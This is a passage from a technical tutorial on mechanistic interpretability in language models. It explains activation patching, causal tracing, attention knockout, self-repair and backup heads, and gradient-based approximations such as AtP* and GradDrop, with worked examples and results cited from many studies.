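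The guarantee holds only if both runs use the same weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged states between a base language model and its fine-tuned version as each judged whether a text came from a human or an AI. The layers after the exchange differ between the two models, so even exchanging all positions need not transfer the whole difference. Below layer 12, exchanging all positions had the clearest effect. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's states at layers 6 to 10, exchanging only the instruction positions before the text transferred 34–48% of the difference.

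### A source token and its copy

A small example shows what happens when a patch covers only some of the positions. A source token holds the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An early head copies the value to a second token, and a late head at the final token reads both. Let $s$ be the value at the source and $u$ the value at the second token, and consider two possible readouts:

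$$Y_{\text{add}} = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}u, \qquad Y_{\text{max}} = \max(s, u)$$

Either readout scores 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Patched site | Additive: noising | Additive: denoising | Maximum: noising | Maximum: denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, before the copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, after the copy | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Second token, after the copy | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
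| Both tokens, after the copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final token, before the late read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final token, after the late read | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the additive readout, patching either token after the copy recovers half of the effect. If the model had spread the value evenly over ten tokens, each patch would recover a tenth, and a researcher looking for large effects might discard all ten.

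The maximum is again an OR structure, with an interaction term of −1 for each token. A researcher who only denoised could conclude that the information is at the source alone, or that it is at the second token alone. Here the redundancy comes from one head copying a value and requires no second mechanism.

Patching the final token before the late read has no effect with either readout, because the token does not yet hold the value and its state is therefore the same in both runs. A zero effect at a single position can thus mean that a copy exists elsewhere, that the information has not arrived yet, or that the position is irrelevant.

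### Single positions in trained models

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) follows a similar chain of copies in Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model. The clean prompt contains "hot dog", and the patches come from a prompt about a cold dog. Patching "dog" at layer 2 destroys the food meaning, and the model continues with "panting heavily". By layer 20, the same patch has no effect. Patching the later word "was" leaves the food meaning intact at layer 2 but removes it completely at layer 20. Although "hot" creates the difference in meaning, patching it never has an effect, because attention in layer 0 has already copied its information to "dog".

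In one experiment on instructions, the patched position comes last. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, questions with a one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For 250 of these prompts, Rana took the residual stream at the position where the answer begins from a run without the instruction and patched it into the same position in the run with the instruction.

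| Change in the forbidden word's probability | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the model obeyed | Under 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Prompts where it disobeyed | Under 0.01 either way | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Rana explains the lack of any early effect by noting that later layers can still read the instruction from other positions. The early layers may well process the instruction at those positions, which this experiment did not patch.

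Layer 27 is the last layer, so a patch after it at the answer position blocks every route from the instruction to the output. The +0.38 measured there must therefore equal the instruction's average total effect on the prompts where the model obeyed. Only the results at earlier layers show at what depth the answer position comes to hold the instruction's effect.

The first version of Rana's paper also reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified, an error that can affect any experiment of this kind. Software often caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time. If a patch alters this cache, later attention reads carry the alteration into the next experiment. The corrected version runs each patch in a fresh pass without cached keys or values.

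Khan, P and Shaik (*Deneb-Vritra*, 2026) patched both ends of a copying step in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token, and the model computes the option's score at the marker. The corrupted input moves each name to another option's description. Khan and colleagues restored clean states in the corrupted run and measured how much of the correct option's lead came back. The results below are for the same 160 questions they used to select components for other tests.

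| Restored positions | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers, names and descriptions | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before layer 13, restoring only the markers has almost no effect, because attention at the markers reads the corrupted names again in the following layers. After about layer 20, restoring only the names has little effect, because attention at the markers has already read them. Restoring both recovers at least 0.86 at every layer, on these questions and on a second set. The shortfall in early layers is probably due to names that differ in length between the two runs, since Khan and colleagues could patch only names with matching token counts (86% of the options).

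At layer 16, the separate recoveries for markers and names add up to 1.46, while the combined patch restores 1.00, so the two groups of positions partly duplicate each other, as the two tokens do under the maximum. Restoring the descriptions alone had no effect at any layer, so they do not account for the overlap.

### Patched values that disappear

Even a successfully patched value may not last until the output. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, measured this in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model. Each prompt contains a passage, a table that assigns a letter to each of several languages, and a question asking which letter matches the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a donor prompt whose passage is in a different language.

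Mazaheri measured the patch's effect with a lens, a fixed linear map that converts an intermediate state into scores for the words in the vocabulary. He recorded how far the patch raised the donor language's percentile rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, in layers 46 to 51.

| Patched layer | Rise in the donor language's rank |
|---|---|
| 33 | +0.0048 (interval includes zero) |
| 36 | +0.0453 |
| 39 | +0.0871 |
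| 42 | +0.0877 |
| 45 | +0.0888 |

A value installed at layer 33 is gone by the readout. About half of the effect survives when the value is installed at layer 36, and nearly all of it survives when the value is installed at layer 39.

Mazaheri favours the explanation that later layers attend again to the passage, which remains unpatched, and work out its original language. The evidence is that survival levels off from layer 39 instead of continuing to grow as fewer layers remain. But later components could also overwrite the patched value, normalisation could shrink it, or it could fail to fit the surrounding activations. Mazaheri says the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

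The deciding experiment would be to patch layer 33 and then mask the passage so that later layers could not attend to it. If the donor's language then survived, re-reading the passage would be the cause of its disappearance; otherwise, one of the other explanations would have to account for it. Mazaheri did not run this test, but did try patching the last twelve tokens of the passage along with the question. This made no difference, but it is little evidence either way because later layers could still get the original language from the rest of the passage.

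Another of Mazaheri's measurements supports part of the re-reading account. The patch at layer 33 lowered the percentile rank of the passage's own language by only 0.0020. The last token therefore still came to represent the original language, although its state at layer 33 came from a different prompt. That information must have arrived from other positions after layer 33. The measurement does not show that its arrival removed the donor's language. The percentile scale also compresses differences near the top.

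The number of patched positions also mattered. In a separate test, Mazaheri measured how often the model chose the letter that its table assigns to the donor's language, minus the average rate for the other wrong letters. Patching one token gave +0.025, with an interval that includes zero, while patching twelve gave +0.338. The single patch did raise the score of the donor's letter relative to the other wrong letters, but too little to change many choices.

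### Maps of position and layer

Repeating a single-position patch at every position and layer produces a map, usually drawn as a grid of tokens against layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues made such maps widely known under the name causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 XL completes factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

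Causal tracing uses three runs. The clean run saves all internal states. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores the clean state at one position and layer, which makes it a denoising experiment. Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5% over 1,000 facts.

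The map had two prominent regions, one at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and one at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues called the first unsurprising, and at the last layer it is guaranteed, because every route to the output passes through that site. In the second, restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points on average. In some prompts the decisive token was elsewhere in the subject, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

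Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

To test whether the restored states act through later MLPs, they cut that route:

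1. Save the MLP outputs at the chosen token in the corrupted run.
2. Restore the clean state at the same token in one layer.
3. Hold the token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, so that they cannot respond to the restored state.
4. Compare the recovery with that of the ordinary patch.

States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs the same way did not produce this change. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the last token.

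The test measures the effect along routes that avoid the MLPs at that one token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* criticises it for not sufficiently suppressing the influence of attention. The 2025 study instead blocks each module's output, and finds that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last subject token in Qwen-based models. The division of labour in GPT-2 XL therefore does not hold for every transformer.

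More recent maps mainly trace when information moves. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) changed one family relation in a short story, such as "brother" to "father", and asked the model how two people in the story were related. It then compared the recovery from patching the changed word with the recovery from patching the last token, across the layers.

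| Recovery at the changed word | Recovery at the last token | Reading by Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The information has not moved on, or the last token will read it directly from the word |
| Low | Low | Intermediate tokens hold some of the information |
| Low | High | The last token has everything it needs |

In most of the pretrained models, recovery at the changed word fell at earlier layers when the story was longer, which suggests that these models begin mixing information across tokens sooner.

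Patching results depend on how the model combines copies of the information. If it takes their maximum, denoising the source restores everything even after the copy, so high recovery at the changed word does not prove that the information has stayed there. In Laya, restoring the names at layer 15 recovered 0.90 of the lead, although the markers already held enough information to recover 0.41.

The direction of the patch also changes the map. In versions of GPT-2 large that Curth and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task, restoring "brother" in a story about an uncle worked much less well than the opposite patch. The attention patterns suggest that this happened because the models attended more to "uncle" and passed more information about it to later tokens, where a patch at the original word could not reach it. A map made in one direction would thus place the transfer earlier than a map made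 in the other.

The order in which patching effects move between token positions can be more reliable across models than the exact layer where they move. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged parts of a prompt and restored clean states one position at a time. At layer 0 of a ten-layer model trained on number sequences, patching a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By layers 3 and 4, the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same order, but the layer where the effect moved differed between tasks.

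A patching map can also show which information moves, if the experiment has more than two possible answers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched a vision-language model and recorded which of five letters it gave as its answer. At the token naming a shape, patches up to layer 19 transferred what the study calls the request, and patches around layer 20 transferred a pointer. The pointer then appeared at a later colon in layers 23 to 29, followed by the answer letter from layer 30. A single score for the correct answer would not distinguish these three signals.

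### Closing the remaining routes

Researchers have three main ways to deal with copies and later reads. Each closes some routes and disturbs the model in a different way.

| Method | Routes it closes | What it disturbs | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a whole span of tokens | Copies inside the span | Replaces everything else those tokens hold | Copies outside the span |
| Hold the patch through all later layers | Reads back into the patched position | Stops that position from responding to the rest of the run | Copies at other positions |
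| Block attention between chosen positions | Direct transfer between them | Changes the attention paid to other tokens | Earlier copies and detours through other tokens |

**Patching a span.** Patching several positions together can reveal contributions too small to see one at a time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found no effect from patching layer 18 at any single position, but a prominent effect from patching all 34 positions together. The study attributes this to small attention contributions at several tokens, as in the additive example.

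Patching more tokens makes the intervention less precise and sometimes does damage. In Mazaheri's test, widening the patch from one token to twelve lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.550. Mazaheri thinks the widest patch partly overwrites the model's own computation and prefers a span of four tokens, which had an effect of +0.125 and an accuracy of 0.800. Accuracy alone cannot measure the damage, because an answer also counts as wrong whenever the patch succeeds in making the model choose the donor's letter.

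*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) patches a chosen layer and all later ones so that later layers cannot suppress the signal. The clean prompts are number sequences whose differences between neighbouring numbers repeat. To predict the next number, the model has to find the right earlier difference and add it to the last number. The corrupted prompt repeats the number 100, so a successful patch should produce 100 plus the difference.

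Chowdhury and colleagues held one earlier token at its clean values from layer $\ell$ onward. They also gave the final token its clean query vectors from layer $\ell + 1$ onward, because nothing in a row of identical numbers would direct its attention to the right place. They had identified token 27 as the location of the required difference, and the patch worked there when it started at layer 14 or later. This shows that the later layers can use the difference stored at token 27, but it does not test whether the model could find that token without the clean queries.

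Starting the patch at an earlier layer worked less well, even though it included every replacement made by the later patch. The additional replacements in the lower layers must therefore interfere with the computation. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the clean and corrupted representations.

Holding a patch across layers also makes it harder to tell when the model can use the patched state. In Mazaheri's task, holding the donor's state from layer 33 onward would include layers 39 to 45, where a patched value persists without being held, so success would not show that the model could use the state from layer 33. Holding a patch also doesn't change copies already made elsewhere. In the additive example, keeping the source at 1 after the copy still recovers only half.

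**Blocking attention.** *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for finding where information travels rather than where it is. The method stops position $r$ from reading position $c$ by setting the attention score between them to $-\infty$ in every head of a layer. The softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1, then gives $c$ a weight of zero.

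They applied this attention knockout to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 factual prompts for each. Blocking the last token from reading the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from reading the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45% at earlier layers. The last token therefore appears to collect information about the relation before information about the subject.

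Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information could have crossed between the two positions in an earlier layer. They therefore blocked attention between them in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. This reduces the problem, but the last token can still receive information about the subject through a third token that attended to the subject in an earlier layer.

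Khan and colleagues checked for such detours in Laya. When names and descriptions conflicted, the model followed the name in 66.9% of cases. Blocking the markers from reading their own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original inputs fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the descriptions from reading the names had little effect, even in all 28 layers, so the name does not reach the marker through the description. Blocking a single layer reduced name-following by at most 41.2 percentage points, compared with 50.7 for all four, so the model can evidently make up for part of a missed read in a neighbouring layer.

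Blocking attention to one position raises the weights on the others, because the weights must still add up to 1. In the additive example, the late head gives the source and its copy a weight of ½ each. If a researcher blocks attention to the source, the copy's weight rises to 1 and the score stays at 1. Noising the source after it has been copied would instead lower the score to ½.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) avoids this by leaving the weights of the other tokens alone. It isolates what a group of tokens $G$ contributes to position $t$ in one layer, and replaces only that part with its value from the paired prompt:

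$$c_{G \to t} = \sum_h \sum_{s \in G} A^h_{t,s}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_s$$

In the additive example, replacing the source's contribution of ½ with 0 lowers the score to ½, as noising does. The contribution includes both the attention weight and the content, so the result alone does not show which caused the drop. Like other interventions on edges between positions, this replacement also leaves the copy at the second token unchanged.

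## Later components that offset or cancel a patch

A patch also changes what later components write, and those changes can cancel most of its effect. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference in the clean run. A later head, B, reads A's output and subtracts 1.5. Noising A removes its 2.0, but B then has nothing to read and stops subtracting, which gives 1.5 back. The logit difference falls by only 0.5:

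$$\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{2.0}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{(-1.5)}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

A ranking by total effect would place A below a head that adds 0.6 and isn't offset by a later component. The same three numbers can also arise if B writes nothing while A is active and adds 1.5 when A's signal is missing.

| | B opposes A | B is a backup for A |
|---|---|---|
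| Clean run | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| A noised | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Total effect of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direct effect of A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Indirect effect of A | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Noising A therefore cannot distinguish an opponent from a backup. They differ in what B writes in the clean run, −1.5 or nothing.

Conversely, a component can have a large total effect but no direct effect. A head at an earlier token position never has a direct effect, because only the final position feeds the logits. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) reports such a case in Llama 3.2 1B. Poonia and Jain gave the model a persona such as "Asian student" and kept multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly under one persona and wrongly under another. The two prompts differed in a single token.

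In the denoising experiments, MLP layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11 had the largest total effects, but only MLP layers near the end had any direct effect. Restoring the first MLP layer at the persona token alone worked almost as well as restoring it at every position. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs add information at the persona token and that the middle attention layers then use it.

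### Computing direct effects on the logits

Write $c_i$ for the component outputs that add up to the final stream at the last position. Let $\sigma$ be the size by which the final normalisation divides the stream, $G$ its learned scaling, and $w$ the difference between the output vectors of the correct and the wrong token. Leaving out constant terms, the logit difference is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i c_i\, G\, w, \qquad \mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{c_i\, G\, w}{\sigma}$$

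If $\sigma$ keeps its clean value, each component has a separate share $\mathrm{DE}_i$, and one run gives every share. Many papers call this method direct logit attribution. The direct effect of a patch that replaces $c_i$ is the difference between the component's old and new shares.

$\sigma$ depends on the whole residual stream, so a patch changes it too. Poonia and Jain compute direct effects by swapping a component's output just before the final normalisation, which then recomputes $\sigma$. Their values therefore include the effect of the change in $\sigma$, which values computed with a fixed $\sigma$ omit.

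Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out how much this matters. If nothing but the normalisation responds when they replace a head's output, the logit of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\sigma'$ is the size of the stream after the replacement. Take a logit of 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ of 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The normalisation has made up 0.19, although no later head or MLP changed its output.

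The ratio tends to exceed 1 because a head that strongly supports the answer usually writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda tested this on head L11H2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, on 99% with the head's average output, and on all of them with zero. For another head in the last layer, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it.

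Across several models, the normalisation compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure depends on limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100%, and Rushing and Nanda treat it as a rough indication.

### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues first observed self-repair in the IOI circuit, where they found the backup name mover heads by knocking out the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, even though these heads seem essential to the task.

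McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They named it after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer with its value from other prompts and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer on the most likely token. When they replace attention layer $m$ of $L$, the compensatory effect is

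$$\mathrm{CE}(m) = \sum_{l=m+1}^{L} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l=m}^{L} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\text{MLP}_l)$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is a layer's direct effect after the replacement minus its direct effect before. The second sum starts at $m$ because layer $m$'s MLP comes after its attention. In the example with heads A and B, the compensatory effect is +1.5 whether B is an opponent or a backup.

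McGrath and colleagues saw both kinds of response. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution, and many late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the most likely token lowered it less. Together, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss at middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, where the match was closest, the loss of direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. Nearly all of that response came from the MLPs. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

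Rushing and Nanda then moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

so a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal costs only 0.2 has a self-repair of 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed it. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the original direct effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

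Part of the repair came from a few neurons that oppose the head as B opposes A. Rushing and Nanda call the loss of this opposition anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons did the repair on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

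### Opposition before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components always oppose the earlier signal in proportion to its strength, and that an ablation merely removes that opposition. A single ablation cannot test this because it compares only two states, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal gradually.

They asked four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the answer, and Ahmad and colleagues call these the core. If a core neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

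$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the clean run, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 when the neuron has its value from the partner statement. An ordinary noising patch is therefore a dose of −1. Zero ablation can produce any dose, depending on $a$ and $a'$. With $a = 3$ and $a' = 1$, it is a dose of −2, which removes the signal for "true" and adds more than the usual signal for "false".

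To measure how a later neuron contributes at each dose, they nested one patch inside another:

1. Set the core to the dose $\lambda$ and record the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the mirrored value, the same distance from the midpoint on the other side, and save the later neuron's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with that saved activation in the later neuron.
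4. Take the drop in score as the neuron's contribution, $E(\lambda)$.

Both scores come from runs with the same dose, so the core's own effect on the score cancels. The proposed law is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Neurons with a negative slope $\gamma$ are counterweights, whose support for the answer grows as the core's signal weakens, while those with a positive slope are relays, which pass the signal on. One Gemma counterweight's support for the answer rose from −2.1 in the clean run to +1.1 at a dose of −1.

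Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions in the stream, most of them the outputs of single neurons. They chose these directions in advance because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Judged by whether their slopes differed reliably from zero, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. To test separately whether the responses were linear, the researchers fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. In the median case, the error was within 9% of the response range. Because the predicted doses lie between the fitted ones, this result rules out a sharp switch but not every gentle curve. The response usually levels off beyond −1.

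Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It also cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. These results are compatible with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's value for another, which may not shorten the stream. They accept that normalisation matters when a researcher deletes a component.

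The straight line shows that the response needs no special trigger, but not that the responding component was already opposing the core in the clean run. In the example with heads A and B, let $a$ be A's contribution to the logit difference, which is 2 in the clean run and 0 after the ablation. An opponent that writes $-0.75a$ contributes −1.5 in the clean run and 0 after the ablation. A backup that writes $1.5 - 0.75a$ contributes 0 in the clean run and 1.5 after the ablation. Both respond linearly with the same slope, but only the first opposes A in the clean run. Telling them apart requires the component's clean contribution, and some of the 81 directions were inert in the clean run.

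The main evidence also comes from one task, with the answer read at one token. Ahmad and colleagues list this as a limitation, although they ran a smaller test on the IOI circuit.

### Which backup heads respond

The IOI test used the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core, and two prompts with their names swapped. Ten heads in the known circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. L10H7, a negative name mover, had the largest slope, seven times the next largest.

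Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the same heads by noising them with and without the name movers in place. For two heads or groups of heads $A$ and $B$, they define the cross-interaction as

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = N(A \cup B) - N(A) - N(B)$$

where $N$ is the noising effect. It equals the change in $B$'s noising effect once $A$ is already ablated, so a true backup for the name movers should have a positive value. Unlike the interaction term for a single site, it compares particular components.

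Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers. Three of those four (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) gained almost nothing when the name movers were removed, though other backup heads did gain.

| Head | Role | Slope (Ahmad and colleagues) | Noising effect when the name movers are ablated (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | −1.25 → +0.27 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | −0.36 → +0.24 |
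| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | +0.05 → +0.31 |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Rises by 0.07 |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Changes by at most 0.02 |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012, not reliably different from zero | Rises by 0.10 |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004, not reliably different from zero | Changes by at most 0.02 |
| L9H0 | Backup | Not tested, same layer as the core | Changes by at most 0.02 |

Both studies find that heads labeled "backup" behave differently from one another. In both, the response is largest in L10H7, followed by L11H2 and L10H2, and almost absent in L10H1. L10H7 and L11H2 suppress the correct answer in the intact model but support it when the name movers are removed, as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts.

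L10H2 fits less well, because it already helped slightly in the intact model and then helped more. The studies' results also differ for L10H6, which gained 0.10 in one and had no reliable slope in the other. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all the names in the prompt and ablated all three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the two names and changed only two of the name movers. Nobody has yet run the gradual doses with the replaced names, so it is not known whether the larger gains under that corruption also follow a straight line.

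The selection of the eight heads may explain why some of them don't respond to knocking out the name movers. Wang and colleagues chose heads whose direct effect passed a threshold after the knockout, so a head that was just as active before it would also pass.

Gong and colleagues search for backups with conditional co-ablation, which measures how much ablating each head changes the output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and ranks the heads by the increase. This ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

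This success could still be consistent with the three heads that gained nothing. Gong and colleagues set head outputs to zero and measured changes in the scores of all tokens, so a head could gain influence without changing the difference between the two names' scores. A backup can also rank high with a small gain if most other heads gain even less.

### How much each response restores

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into its sources. They zeroed heads that copy the correct name to the output in IOI sentences, and wrote the loss in the logit difference as

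$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $H$ is the loss that remains at the output. Copy-suppression heads push down the name the model is about to predict, and $R$ is the amount recovered when they push it down less. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation. The suppression heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits in the clean run, so they could not have supplied all the repair unless they had begun to raise the answer's logit. Some of the 0.51 may also come from weaker suppression by other components, so it cannot be treated as a measure of backup activity alone.

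The amount that later components restore varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. Suppression heads had subtracted 1.1 logits in the smaller model's clean run, compared with 0.2 in the larger one's, so weakening them could restore more. Heads with the same direct effect can therefore seem unimportant in a small model and important in a large one.

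### Cancellation in gradient estimates

Offsetting effects cause a further problem for fast approximations to patching. Patching every component separately takes one run per component, which is too slow for millions of neurons. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(r) - n(c)\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

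Here $n(c)$ and $n(r)$ are a component's activations on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the score. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ is taken in the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all components.

*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) examines when attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of activation patching's effects, misses important components. One cause is saturated attention, where small changes in a query or key barely move the attention weights even though the full patch would. Recomputing the weights exactly fixes most of these cases.

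The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.9, so the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, giving −1.995, the estimated total is 0.005, which makes the component look 20 times less important than it is.

Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem with GradDrop. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from a component to the output, and each path passes through some layers and skips others. GradDrop sets the gradient through one layer to zero, which removes every path through that layer, as if the layer's output stayed at its clean value. It does this for each of the $L$ layers in turn and combines the absolute values:

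$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

The formula divides by $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. For a distribution of prompts, the result is the average over the prompt pairs.

Suppose the component in the example is in layer 9 of a 12-layer model and its entire indirect effect runs through layer 10. Dropping layer 10 gives an estimate of 2.0, dropping layer 9 gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten layers gives 0.005. The combined estimate is 2.05 / 11, or about 0.19. This is nearly twice the true total effect, but it is large enough that a researcher would patch the component and measure its effect properly.

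Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation was the cause by dividing the direct effect by the total effect, ignoring signs. This ratio is 4 for head A in the first example and 20 for the component here. For neurons in Pythia-12B on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, the three most serious misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect and 0 among all neurons. The ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 are strong evidence of cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between different indirect routes, which the ratio cannot detect.

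AtP\* combines GradDrop with the attention fix. GradDrop needs up to one extra backward pass per layer. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation usually differs from prompt to prompt, so Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. The same decomposition applies to edge estimates.

GradDrop does not find dormant backups, because all its gradients come from the intact model. In Gong and colleagues' test, AtP\* with GradDrop ranked a documented backup above another head only 67% of the time. A version that compared AtP\* scores before and after removing the name movers reached 94%, about the same as conditional co-ablation.

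## Path patching step by step

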